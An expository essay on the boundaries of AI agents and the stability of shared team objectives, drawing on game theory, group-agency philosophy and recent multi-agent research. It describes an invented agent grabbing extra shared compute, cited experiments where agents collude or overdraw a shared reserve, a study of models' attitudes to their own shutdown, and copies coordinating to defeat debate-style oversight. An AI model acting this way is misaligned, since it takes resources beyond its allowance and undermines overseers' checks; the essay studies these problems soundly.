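# Individual or group: where to draw the boundary of an AI agent, and why a shared team objective is hard to keep stable

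## What the boundary question asks

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that can affect one another's actions or knowledge. An agent here is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as choosing actions to reach a goal, called its objective. When several agents work together, each may have its own objective, or the group as a whole may have a single objective that its members carry out together. The self-boundary is the line between the agent whose objective matters and its surroundings. Where people draw it affects which actions look rational, what developers reward in training and who takes the blame for a failure.

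The question is older than AI. Lawyers treat a corporation as an agent in addition to its employees. Shortly after the Second World War, the philosopher H. D. Lewis objected that only individuals act and that talk of a group acting is at most shorthand. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) extends this dispute to software. A similar question arises in biology, where *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes cancer as cells whose boundary between self and world has shrunk. The question has recently become practical for AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that commercial coding tools already start several worker agents on parts of a task in parallel, though in mid-2026 organisations still rarely built systems of connected agents on purpose.

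Suppose a company puts four software agents to work on one program. One writes the database code, one writes the user interface, one runs the tests and one keeps the documentation. All four share a daily allowance of computing time, and in the evening the company gives the finished program a single score. One afternoon the database agent uses 50% more than its quarter of the allowance, which makes its code faster. The testing agent then runs out of computing time with a third of the tests left, a serious bug gets through, and the score drops.

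Whether taking the extra compute was a mistake depends on which objective counts, and the usage log shows the same entry under either one. If the objective is the quality of the database code, the agent made no mistake, since it found a resource that helped and used it. If the objective is the evening's score, taking the compute was a defection, an action that benefits a member at the expense of the group. But if slow database code had been holding the whole program back, the extra compute could have raised the score, and a member devoted to the group would have taken it too.

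The remedy also differs. Someone who judges the agent by its own objective will say that it behaved as built and will change the budget rule or the goal, while someone who judges it by the group's objective will want to correct the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists attribution, which means tracing an outcome back to the agents and people responsible, as one of four governance practices that multi-agent systems put under strain, partly because some bad outcomes have no single point of failure.

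The case is invented, but researchers have run similar experiments. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues had several agents compete for a limited supply of cheap computing time, and found that two of them could tacitly fast-track each other while delaying the rest. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents, each trying to keep its own electricity service running, overdrew a shared reserve when energy was scarce.

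### Three questions that people run together

"Where is the boundary?" can be a question about prediction, about design, or about how an agent represents itself.

One version of the boundary question is which way of dividing a system into agents best predicts what the system will do. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as an agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour (the next section gives the formal test). Their simplest example is the actor-critic, a common design for learning systems with two parts. The critic aims only to estimate accurately how much reward an action will bring, and the actor picks whatever action the critic rates highly. Neither part aims at the reward itself, yet assuming that the pair aims at reward best predicts what it will do. Since the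 boundary depends on what helps an observer predict behaviour, a group can count as one agent even if nobody meant it to be one. Jørgensen and colleagues study this for safety reasons, because several simple systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has alone.

A designer has something else to settle, namely which objective to train. Huang and colleagues write down a separate objective for each agent and another for the system, and nothing in the mathematics makes the two coincide. A survey of language-model agents by Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, expresses the choice as a blend:

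member's payoff = α × (private payoff) + (1 − α) × (team payoff), with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 1 each member works for itself, while at α = 0 the members have a shared objective, meaning one goal or reward signal for all of them. The best objective to train depends on the behaviour it produces, so zero is not always the right choice, even for a designer who wants teamwork. Huang and colleagues studied a failure in which shared rewards, combined with penalties for idling, pull agents out of their assigned roles. In the company's case, that would mean the testing agent rewriting the database code because it had a free hour.

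Another part of the boundary question is what an agent takes itself to be. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, observe that a language model has no natural, unique self-boundary. Its "I" could refer to its weights (the trained parameters), the process now running, a family of related models, its goal or its preferences. They fine-tuned five open-weight models separately on each of these conceptions, using 1,200 short dialogues per conception. The dialogues stated what "I" refers to and when it ends, and the researchers filtered out anything that expressed a wish or a value. They then told each model about a second deployment identical to its own and asked whether that deployment was itself. The original models answered yes less than 1% of the time, models trained on the goal conception 80% of the time, and models trained on the running-process conception never.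 When asked about a proposal to shut the model down and give its work to the identical copy, goal models approved 95% of the time, process models 11% and the original models 47%.

This could matter a good deal for the four agents, which may well be copies of one model. A copy that counts the other three as itself might not regard compute that goes to a teammate as a loss. This is a guess, because Hao and Ho had their models pick options in one-off written scenarios, with no shared budget and no real actions, and did not test whether the conceptions survive further training.

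Answering one of these questions does not settle the other two. The company can reward all four agents on the evening score and still predict their behavior best by treating them as four separate choosers. An agent that considers itself a single running process can still be a good team member, just as most employees see themselves as individuals and work well in teams. The actor and the critic need no conception of themselves. Developers who give agents a team goal cannot assume from this that the agents will act as a team. That depends on the agents' incentives, which game theory has standard tools to analyze.

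### The dilemma in one table

Game theory represents an objective by payoffs, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for a player. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash defined in 1950, is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest checking that no player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their choices at once.

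A simpler version of the case has two agents, A and B, instead of four. An agent cooperates if it keeps to its share of the compute and defects if it takes more.

| A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| cooperates | defects | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| defects | cooperates | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| defects | defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If B defects, A gets −3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation fails the announcement test because each player would switch to defecting on hearing that the other will cooperate.

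This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the payoffs need not stand for selfish interests. Members of a group who rationally pursue separate goals of any kind may all achieve less than if they had not done so. The database agent can therefore face the dilemma just because it cares about database code, even if it isn't greedy.

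Holt and Roth report that human players often managed some cooperation in the first experiment and in many since, so the equilibrium does not reliably predict how people play. The analysis does explain why cooperation in such games is hard to sustain.

The dilemma disappears if A and B both have the sum of the payoffs as their only goal, so that the last column of the table replaces the two before it. If B cooperates, A chooses between a total of 6 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and so cooperates. Neither player is tempted to defect when the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, and both players rank it above every other outcome.

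A smaller problem remains even when both agents care only about the total. If A expects B to defect, A compares a total of 1 for cooperating with 2 for defecting, and defects. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, and the agents could get stuck there through bad expectations. This depends on the particular numbers, which make the total lower when one agent defects than when both do. In a prisoner's dilemma where every act of cooperation raises the total, players who care only about the total would cooperate whatever they expected. The remaining problem is one of coordination. The players have no conflict of interest, so neither has a reason to mislead the other about its plans. But two agents with the same objective are not yet one agent, because a single agent controlling both moves would choose the pair worth 6.

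A member need not be wholly devoted to the team for cooperation to hold. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask how large a share of the sum must be added to each player's own payoff before the best joint outcome becomes an equilibrium. For this table, with a share s, cooperating against a cooperator yields 3 + 6s and defecting yields 4 + s, so cooperation holds once s reaches one-fifth. In the blend above, with the sum as the team payoff, a member could put five-sixths of the weight on its private payoff and still gain nothing by defecting alone.

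The result is fragile in two ways. First, the measure requires only that some equilibrium be the best outcome, and in this table no share of the sum is large enough to remove the equilibrium in which both defect. Second, the threshold depends heavily on the temptation to defect. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 4 to 8 and nothing else changes, the required share rises from one-fifth of the sum to five times the sum. A private stake is anything a member gains or loses that the shared objective does not count, and a designer who misjudges these stakes can badly misjudge the share required.

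If the members of a group really have the group's total payoff as their goal, they have no reason to defect on one another. The harder question is whether anyone can give actual AI systems that goal and keep it stable.

### What "stable" can mean

Keeping it true is a matter of stability, and writers use the word for at least three different properties.

In the game-theoretic sense, a shared objective is stable when no member gains by departing from it while the others stick to it. Hao and colleagues measure how far an objective falls short of this by the "deviation gain", the most a member could add to its reward by changing only its own behaviour. At mutual cooperation in the table, the deviation gain is 4 − 3 = 1 if players want their private payoffs and zero if they want only the sum.

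That test takes the payoffs as fixed, but training can change them by changing what a member pursues. A shared objective is stable under training when further training does not erode it. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) shows how closely behaviour can follow the reward. Agents that learned from their individual rewards commonly ended up with poor collective outcomes. As the experimenters had them share more of their rewards, the initially selfish policies gave way to collective ones past a critical threshold. If reward can move agents in that direction, it can presumably move them back. If the company's agents care only about the evening score, and the company then trains each of them for a month on how quickly it finishes its own part, the shared objective may be gone by the end of the month, even though no member had anything to gain by departing from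 it.

Selection can change a team's membership without changing any individual agent. A shared objective is stable under selection when the process that decides which agents stay, spread or disappear does not favour agents that ignore the objective. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, and that it tends to favour selfish ones. The paper is about future AI systems competing with people and reports no measurements, but the mechanism it describes requires very little. Suppose the company reviews its agents every week and replaces the one with the weakest individual record with a copy of the one with the strongest. An agent that takes extra compute for itself will tend to have a strong record, and its neighbours will tend to have weak ones. After a few weeks, most of the team may be copies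 of the agent that took extra compute, even though no agent has changed its objective and no one has retrained a model.

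## When a group of agents counts as one agent

A team can have its own objective only if it is itself an agent, not just several agents working side by side. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed tests for telling the difference, but the tests disagree about some groups. One group useful for comparing them is a crowd of people who happen to be walking down a busy street. Another is the company's team of four software agents on a good day, when they follow a common plan, keep one list of known faults and give computing time to whichever part of the program is delaying the rest.

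### Beliefs, goals and a capacity to act

The best-known test comes from *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. They count a group as an agent if it has representations (states that encode how things are), motives (states that encode how it would like things to be) and a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those motives. None of these conditions requires a brain, and in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) List applies them to robots. He also suggests that a firm or a state is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware.

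The crowd fails the test because it has no beliefs or destination of its own, though each pedestrian does, and treating it as an agent would explain nothing about what happens on the street. The software team passes fairly easily. Its fault list represents the state of the program, its plan records its goals, and its members carry out the plan through their edits. Cooperation alone is not enough. List denies that striking workers, or villagers who join forces to provide a public good, form a group agent, because the individuals still make the decisions.

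A team's "belief" can differ from what every member believes, even when the members' votes fully determine it. Suppose the team decides by majority vote whether each of the program's four parts is sound, and releases the program if all four pass. Each agent knows of a fault in its own part and thinks the other three parts are fine. Every part then passes by three votes to one, so the team judges all four parts sound and releases the program, although every member believes that it has a fault.

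The example is invented, but List points to formal results showing that the problem is general. If a group is to be rational as a whole, its view on a question often cannot be a simple function of its members' views on that question. All four agents voted honestly, so the blame seems to lie with the voting rule. List accordingly counts designing an organisation among the roles that can make a person responsible for what the organisation does.

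### Parts that keep each other going

List and Pettit's conditions describe what an agent can do but leave rather open where the agent ends. *What kinds of groups are group agents?* (Lewis-Martin, 2022) starts from that gap and argues that an agent has to mark itself off from its environment, whether or not anyone is observing it. The things in a workspace don't meet this condition, because they form a system only when someone finds them useful together.

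Lewis-Martin's proposal, autonomous individuation, has two conditions. The first, operational closure, is that the processes that make up the system sustain one another: A sustains B, B sustains C, and C sustains A. The second, precariousness, is that each process would run down without the others. The roots, stem and leaves of a plant meet both conditions. The sun is not part of the plant, because the plant needs the sun but does nothing to keep it shining. Customers are similarly outside a business.

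Two people who agree to paint their house together do not form a group agent on this account, because if one gets injured the other can carry on painting. If the same two people run a painting firm, with one finding the jobs and the other doing them, they may well form one, since the firm folds if either role goes unfilled. A university also counts, and so do strangers on a beach who form a human chain to get a lifebelt to a struggling swimmer. List and Pettit exclude the chain because it has no single system of belief and desire from which an observer could predict what it will do next. Lewis-Martin replies that agents don't need to have minds or last for any minimum time.

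The crowd on the street fails again, since half of the walkers could go home and the rest would walk on. The software team is a harder case than it was under List and Pettit's test. If the testing agent stops, the database agent can keep writing code all afternoon, much like the remaining house painter. Over a few months, though, the database agent may stop too, because untested programs sell badly, the company runs out of money, and nobody starts the agent in the morning. But that loop runs through the company's sales and payroll, so the self-sustaining individual would be the company, with the four agents among its parts. Lewis-Martin would accept this, and criticises rival accounts for overlooking the machines and software inside modern organisations.

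The team has goals and acts on them, but it may not maintain itself. Someone who fears that a group of AI agents will be hard to switch off has reason to care whether it maintains itself, but the group's goals are more useful for predicting what it will do with its computing time.

### The causal test

Jørgensen and colleagues based their test on prediction. They treat the group as a black box and set no requirements for its inner states or for how its parts sustain one another. The test has three steps.

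The first is to draw a causal game, a diagram whose variables are decisions, chance events and rewards, with arrows showing which variables influence which. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. A decision's mechanism is the agent's policy, and a reward's mechanism is the rule that turns outcomes into reward. An experimenter can change one mechanism, such as a reward rule, and see which policies change in response.

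A rationality relation defines rational behaviour by specifying, for every setting of the other mechanisms, which policies an agent with a given utility function might adopt. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, as payoffs do. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use a version in which the permitted policies are the best responses, judged by expected utility. A decision counts as an agent relative to that utility function if, in every setting, its policy is one of those permitted.

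This definition is far too broad. If we assign a stone a constant utility function, everything the stone does is a best response. Describing the stone this way never yields a false prediction, because it yields none. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms, even when its immediate inputs are the same. This excludes the stone, which falls the same way regardless of what anyone is rewarding.

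The last step is abstraction. The researchers write down a second, simpler causal game in which one decision stands in for several, together with a dictionary between the two games. One part of the dictionary, τ, translates outcomes, and another, ω, translates interventions. The simple game is a valid abstraction if

outcomes of the detailed game after intervention *y*, translated by τ = outcomes of the simple game after intervention ω(*y*)

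for every intervention that ω covers, including the intervention of doing nothing. Both sides are probability distributions, so the two games have to agree on how likely each outcome is. A group is a collective agent when such a simple game exists and the merged decision in it is an agent.

#### The actor and the critic

The actor-critic pair, in which the actor follows the critic's estimates of reward, shows the test at work. Suppose there are two actions and two states of the world. State 0 yields a reward 20% of the time and state 1 yields one 80% of the time. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 does so with probability 0.6. An accurate critic then rates the actions as follows:

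- action 0: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38
- action 1: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56

The actor picks action 1. If the two reward rates are then swapped, an accurate critic revises its ratings to 0.62 for action 0 and 0.44 for action 1, and the actor switches to action 0.

The actor would not have switched by itself. It chooses actions based only on the critic's ratings, so a change in the reward rule does not affect it unless the ratings change too. The critic takes no action in the world. But a single agent maximizing reward would have chosen action 1 before the swap and action 0 after it, exactly as the pair did. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for all values of these probabilities.

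A standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram had suggested that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state of the world, although the system as a whole plainly works to reach rewarding states. The proof resolves this puzzle by showing that the incentive appears only when one considers the two together.

The result assumes a critic that has already learned accurate ratings, so it may not hold for a system partway through training. The simple game also has no variable for the critic, so it cannot predict what would happen if someone tampered with the ratings.

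#### Why a shared goal is not enough

In the dilemma over computing time, two agents who both cared only about the total could still get stuck at the worse equilibrium. Such a pair also fails the causal test, as Jørgensen and colleagues show with a small example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, gets 1 if both choose 0, and gets nothing if their choices differ. Either matching choice is an equilibrium, but a single agent controlling both moves would always choose 1 for both. The abstraction fails because the two-agent game has two solutions and the single-agent version has only one.

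The outcome changes if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice, which the paper calls first-mover rationality. Both then choose 1, and the pair counts as one agent. The same would be true of agents that use team reasoning, where each asks what "we" should do. So whether a pair with a shared objective counts as one agent or two can depend on how its members make decisions, even if the reward stays the same.

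Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if every member's policy stays fixed whatever happens to the other mechanisms and the translation loses no information about the group's inputs. For example, four scripts that run the same steps regardless of how the company scores them do not form a non-trivial agent. The researchers hope that theorems of this kind could support safety methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and which fails if they collude. This theorem will help little with debate, because the agents in a debate are supposed to adapt to each other.

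#### The crowd and the team again

If a city closes one side of a street, pedestrians reroute, each towards a separate destination. A goal invented to fit the crowd's movements today would be of little use for predicting its movements tomorrow. A crowd leaving a burning hall is harder to classify, because everyone wants to get out. If one of three exits is blocked, a single agent controlling everyone would divide them between the other two, while a real crowd may well jam the nearer one.

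To check whether the software team acts as one agent, the company could change the evening score so that bugs count double. A single agent would respond by moving computing time from new features to testing. The one-agent description passes this check if the four agents do the same, and fails if each just keeps improving its own part, even if the shared plan looked sensible.

### Countries as agents

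Real groups will rarely match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tried measuring how close a group comes. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*a* × *q* − *b* × *q*² − *d* × *Q*²,

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. Citizens thus gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from everybody's. The interventions lowered *a* for various citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

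The researchers calculated the resulting equilibrium among all the citizens. They then tried to predict it from a simpler game whose only players were the five countries, each with a utility function of the same form. They trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, and tested it on another 500. The baseline was to predict that an intervention changes nothing.

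The comparison covers three voting rules. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule picks the level with the highest total utility and uses payments to give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully. Median voting picks the middle vote. Random dictatorship lets one randomly drawn citizen decide for the whole country. The errors below are mean absolute errors in pollution, summed over the five countries.

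| Voting rule | Error, baseline | Error, countries as agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result is mostly a check on the method. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of the same form as the country's, so an exact translation is guaranteed to exist. Median voting has no such guarantee. Under random dictatorship, the country follows one coherent utility function on any single occasion, that of the citizen in charge, but it has no lasting preferences because the next draw brings a different citizen.

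The median result is weaker evidence than it looks. The network received the changes to all 1,000 citizens as input and could set one parameter freely for each country. In the five-player game, any combination of five pollution levels is the equilibrium for some setting of those parameters. A flexible enough network could therefore learn to match any voting rule that always gives the same outcome for the same preferences, even if the countries did not behave much like agents. A stricter experiment would let each country's parameter depend only on that country's citizens. The simulation does show how one might quantify collective agency, which the philosophical accounts don't attempt.

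### When the members are copies

All of these tests start from a list of members. For groups of people, we can make that list by counting bodies, but for AI systems it is much less obvious what to count.

*The Pando Problem* (2025), an essay on AI individuality, takes its name from a grove of aspens in Utah. Pando has around 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. Chop one down and the others stay up, yet by some estimates the grove is the largest single organism on Earth. The essay lists several things that a person talking to an AI might be talking to:

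- this one conversation
- the trained weights, which can run many conversations at once
- the model family, which keeps its name and roughly its character through updates
- a character, or persona, where one set of weights can support several characters and fine-tuning can probably recreate a character on different weights
- today's AI systems as a whole, whose similar training might make them act like a loosely coordinated organism

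The company's four agents may be a single model with four sets of instructions. The team then has four members if we count by conversation but only one if we count by weights, and the company's competitors may be using the same model at the same time.

Whether we treat a group as one agent or several matters because many safety schemes set AI systems against each other, for example by having one check another's work. Game theory's predictions about such schemes depend on who the players are. *The Pando Problem* suggests trying a sword fight between your own two hands, with a toothpick in each. You can easily stage something that looks like a contest, but a real one is difficult because whatever controls the right hand knows too much about the left.

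Still, identical weights do not make two copies one agent. In the game where both can choose 1 and get 2, copies that always choose alike could both choose 0 and get 1. They avoid this if each treats its own choice as evidence of the other's, because each then compares only "both 0" with "both 1". *The Pando Problem* describes this as a way for similar systems to coordinate without communicating. It works less well the more the copies' situations differ, as they do for the database agent and the testing agent, which spend all day reading different files. The weights also do not fix what a copy regards as itself, since Hao and Ho could shift that substantially with 1,200 short dialogues.

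Personas also make agents harder to count. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that a character in a chat cannot be a lasting entity with a mind, because several models may take turns producing it within one conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against this view in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. The dispute may matter less for deciding where a team's boundary lies, because a character that keeps the same aims wherever it runs is useful for predicting behaviour even if Birch is right about minds.

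The essay warns that people who picture an AI as a human-like individual may expect its goals to be more stable than they are, and may miss cooperation between systems they think of as separate.

### Agents made of agents

If a conversation, a model and a company can all be agents, we may not need to choose between them. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* argues for studying several levels at once. Corporations contain departments and states contain citizens, and it is often useful to treat both the whole (the superagent) and its parts (the subagents) as having goals. Kulveit says he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real superagent from agents that are merely spending time together. His working test is whether it makes sense to model the collective as an agent.

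Kulveit's main complaint is that no good mathematics exists for such systems. Kulveit wants a theory that describes the whole and its parts as the same type of object, so that it can be applied again one level up. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails this requirement because a contract is not an agent. The theory should also represent goals, beliefs and conflicts between levels, such as when a corporation wants to make its employees more loyal or a superagent gains agency at the expense of its subagents.

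Jørgensen and colleagues' causal account seems to meet the first of these demands, because the merged decision in the simple game is the same kind of thing as the decisions it replaces. Conflict between levels seems harder to fit into the account. The detailed game and the simple game describe the same events, so the group in one description cannot act on the members in the other.

A reviewer of Kulveit's post gave a toy example in which two agents each act with intent but the pair as a whole does not. Each agent chooses heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin, and both choose the flip. This can make sense for each agent individually, because flipping is the best it can do if it expects the other to exploit any predictable choice. But no goal for the pair makes two coin flips the best joint choice. The flips produce each of the four possible results equally often, so their average value can't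 exceed that of the best result, which the pair could have picked directly.

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) ask when a population of AI agents is really many agents. They argue that a society needs shared rules, autonomous members, and enough scale and sustained interaction to produce patterns that no individual explains. They say it also needs individualised objectives, which a member can pursue even when they conflict with those of other members or of the system. These objectives don't have to differ, so traders who all want to maximise their own profit can form a society.

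By this standard, a coding system with a planner, an executor and a reviewer is not a society. Its agents exist only to serve the common goal, so Lee and colleagues treat the whole system as the smallest unit that acts independently. Similarly, they regard trading programs that rigidly execute preset strategies as a society of the firms that run them, rather than of the programs themselves. They believe no existing system fully has all four properties.

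The roles that designers assign to a group's members can't establish in advance whether the group counts as one agent. One has to see what the members do when the goals of their own part conflict with those of the whole. Judged by its assigned roles, the company's team looks just like the planner, executor and reviewer, and would presumably count as one unit. But the database agent's assigned role was also entirely subordinate to the program, and it still took 50% more than its share of the computing time at the program's expense. By Lee and colleagues' own criterion, an agent that does this has an objective of its own.

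### Is the boundary only in the observer's frame?

A sceptic may reply that the boundary of an agent is a matter of perspective, so an AI team need not have one true boundary. David Abel and colleagues argued in 2025 that agency is frame-dependent, meaning that whether something counts as an agent depends on choices such as which variables to look at and which goals to attribute to it. An economist can describe an ant colony as a market and a biologist can describe it as an organism, and both descriptions work.

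The philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance already includes part of this. Taking this stance means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires and checking whether the resulting predictions succeed. For Dennett, to be an agent is to be usefully predictable in this way. Kulveit draws on this idea, and the causal test takes a similar approach.

But an observer's choice of frame can still be tested, because frames that fit the same observations can make different predictions about interventions. Before the reward rates were swapped, "the actor follows these fixed ratings" and "the pair pursues reward" both predicted action 1, so someone who only watched the system could not have told them apart. Once the critic had relearned after the swap, only the second description was right.

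The observer still has to decide which variables to include, which interventions the dictionary should cover and how much error to tolerate. Jørgensen and colleagues say that any further restrictions on the dictionary must come from the context. If the company wants to know how the team will react to a new scoring rule, it could reasonably treat the team as one agent. A security auditor who wants to know what happens when an attacker takes over one agent could reasonably treat the team as four. These views don't contradict each other because they answer different questions, and either could turn out to be wrong.

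List holds that an agent must really have representations, motives and a capacity to act on them. Being able to predict something's behavior by treating it as an agent is, for him, good evidence of agency, but does not make it an agent. He argues that social science cannot explain firms and states without attributing goals to them, and that we should provisionally accept as real whatever our best explanations require. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, draws a similar contrast for AI systems and adds that a realist account of agency should require some unity of purpose.

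The two views will usually agree about a team that has passed many trials, but they can differ about untested conditions. If the team's fault list and plan produce its behaviour, there is some reason to expect the same behaviour on a new kind of project. If we know only that the one-agent description has worked so far, that expectation depends on the range of interventions tested. That range leaves out the condition most likely to split the team if it has never faced a serious shortage of computing time.

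## Choosing as an individual and choosing as a member of a team

When an agent on the company's team runs short of compute, it can ask what it should do, given what the other three will probably do. Or it can ask what the team should do and then do its own part, which philosophers and economists call team reasoning. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the idea separately. Bacharach (2006), in *The Hi-Lo Paradox, from Beyond Individual Choice*, describes team members who each see a reason to do their part in whichever combination of actions best achieves the group's goal. He died before finishing the book, and Sugden edited it with the philosopher Natalie Gold. Bacharach, Sugden and Gold disagree about much, including what a member should do when it doubts the others.

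### An easy game that standard theory cannot solve

Jørgensen and colleagues used the game Hi-Lo to show that two agents with the same goal may still not count as one agent. Two players each choose "high" or "low" without consulting each other. Each player gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ.

People find Hi-Lo trivial. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) reports an experiment by Nicholas Bardsley in which 54 of 56 Dutch students chose high. The result was the same whether high paid ten times as much as low or only a ninth more.

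Oddly, standard game theory does not imply that both players should choose high. Suppose A is perfectly rational and knows that B is too. A can conclude only that B will choose whatever is best given what B expects of A. But B's expectation depends on what B thinks A expects, and so on without end. This chain never favours high over low, since a shared expectation of either one would be self-fulfilling. High would be the better bet if A assumed that B picks at random, but a rational B does not pick at random. Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory that solving such a simple game should require assuming imperfect rationality.

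They write out the reasoning that does lead to high as an argument with four premises:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. Each of us identifies with the group, meaning that each thinks of it as a single agent with a single objective.
3. Each of us wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. One combination of actions gives the group a higher payoff than any other.

The conclusion is that I should do my part of that combination. Every premise except the first must be common knowledge, meaning that every member knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In Hi-Lo the best combination is for both to choose high, so each chooses high. No premise is a prediction of the other player's move, so the endless chain of expectations does not arise. If the group has only one member, the argument reduces to ordinary individual reasoning, which Gold and Sugden therefore treat as a special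 case.

By the same argument, both agents should cooperate in the dilemma over computing time, because the total is 6 if both keep to their share and at most 2 otherwise.

### Caring about the team and choosing as a team

Many game theorists strongly reject that conclusion. Ken Binmore called cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma the result of "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He argues that if people cooperate, the payoffs in the table cannot be what they care about, and the analyst should correct the table first.

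Correcting the payoffs in the table is a good way to represent "I care about you". Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt add a dislike of being better or worse off than others, and Matthew Rabin adds a wish to return kindness for kindness. Gold and Sugden call this payoff transformation. Team reasoning also changes which payoffs matter, but it does so by changing the chooser from "I" to "we", which they call agency transformation.

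Hi-Lo separates the two ideas. The players' payoffs are always equal, so a dislike of inequality changes nothing. A wish to return kindness doesn't rule out both choosing low, because each is then doing the other as much good as it can, given the other's choice, and neither has any unkindness to repay. Two players could care deeply about each other and still have no reason to expect the other to choose high.

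Mutual defection likewise remained an equilibrium in the compute dilemma when each agent cared about the total. *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (Gold, 2014) cites Bacharach's general result that, when individuals each adopt the team's payoff as their own, every optimal team plan is an equilibrium, but some equilibria are not optimal plans.

### Doubt about who is on the team

Bacharach thought that players may reason as individuals or as team members, depending on how they see the game. He compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Players may see a problem "for us" if they notice that both do better by cooperating, or a problem "for me" if they notice that the other player could double-cross them. He thought this could explain why, as Gold and Sugden report, 40 to 50% of people typically cooperate in anonymous, one-off dilemmas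 played for money.

In his model, each player independently sees the problem as "ours" with probability *w*, and otherwise defects. Players who see it as "ours" know *w*, and they look for the plan that is best for the team given that the other player may not be following it. With the company's payoffs and the sum as the team's goal, the plan "cooperate" has three possible results:

| Who reasons as a team member | Probability | Total payoff |
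|---|---|---|
| both | *w*² | 6 |
| only one | 2*w*(1 − *w*) | 1 |
| neither | (1 − *w*)² | 2 |

The expected total is

6*w*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*) + 2(1 − *w*)² = 6*w*² − 2*w* + 2.

The plan "defect" always yields 2, so cooperation is better only if 6*w*² is greater than 2*w*, which means that *w* must exceed 1/3. A plan in which only one player is to cooperate yields 2 − *w* and never beats defection.

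Suppose both agents are team reasoners, but each puts the chance that the other is one at 1/4. The plan "cooperate" then has an expected total of 1.875, which is less than the 2 they get by defecting. So both defect, although cooperating would have given a total of 6. Both agents want only the best total, and they miss it only because each doubts that the other is a team reasoner.

The threshold depends on the team's total payoff from one-sided cooperation. If the lone cooperator gets −5 instead of −3, *w* must exceed 0.6. If the lone defector gets 8 instead of 4, one-sided cooperation yields a total of 5, which beats the 2 from mutual defection, so a team reasoner should cooperate however unlikely the other player is to do the same. This result is rather awkward, because a larger temptation to exploit cooperators should make team reasoners cooperate unconditionally, even though each risks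 getting −3 while the other player gets 8.

Sugden rejects this consequence. *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (Sugden, 2014) argues that someone who wants to cooperate need not act on a team plan without adequate assurance that the others will too. Gold and Sugden compare his version to a treaty that takes effect once enough countries have ratified it. Each member commits in advance but doesn't have to do anything until the others have also committed. Bacharach's team reasoner, by contrast, tries to get the best result for the group even when some members don't do their part.

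Sugden suggests that members can get that assurance from public commitments or long experience of how others behave. Roth (2014) argues in *Team reasoning and shared intention* that if team reasoning is to be fundamentally different from individual reasoning, a member's confidence that the others are team reasoners must be rational without resting on evidence in the usual way. This problem seems most serious for Hi-Lo, where good evidence that the other player will choose high already gives an individual reasoner enough reason to choose high. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, an individual reasoner who is certain that the other will cooperate still defects, so team reasoning differs from individual reasoning there even if a member's confidence rests on ordinary evidence.

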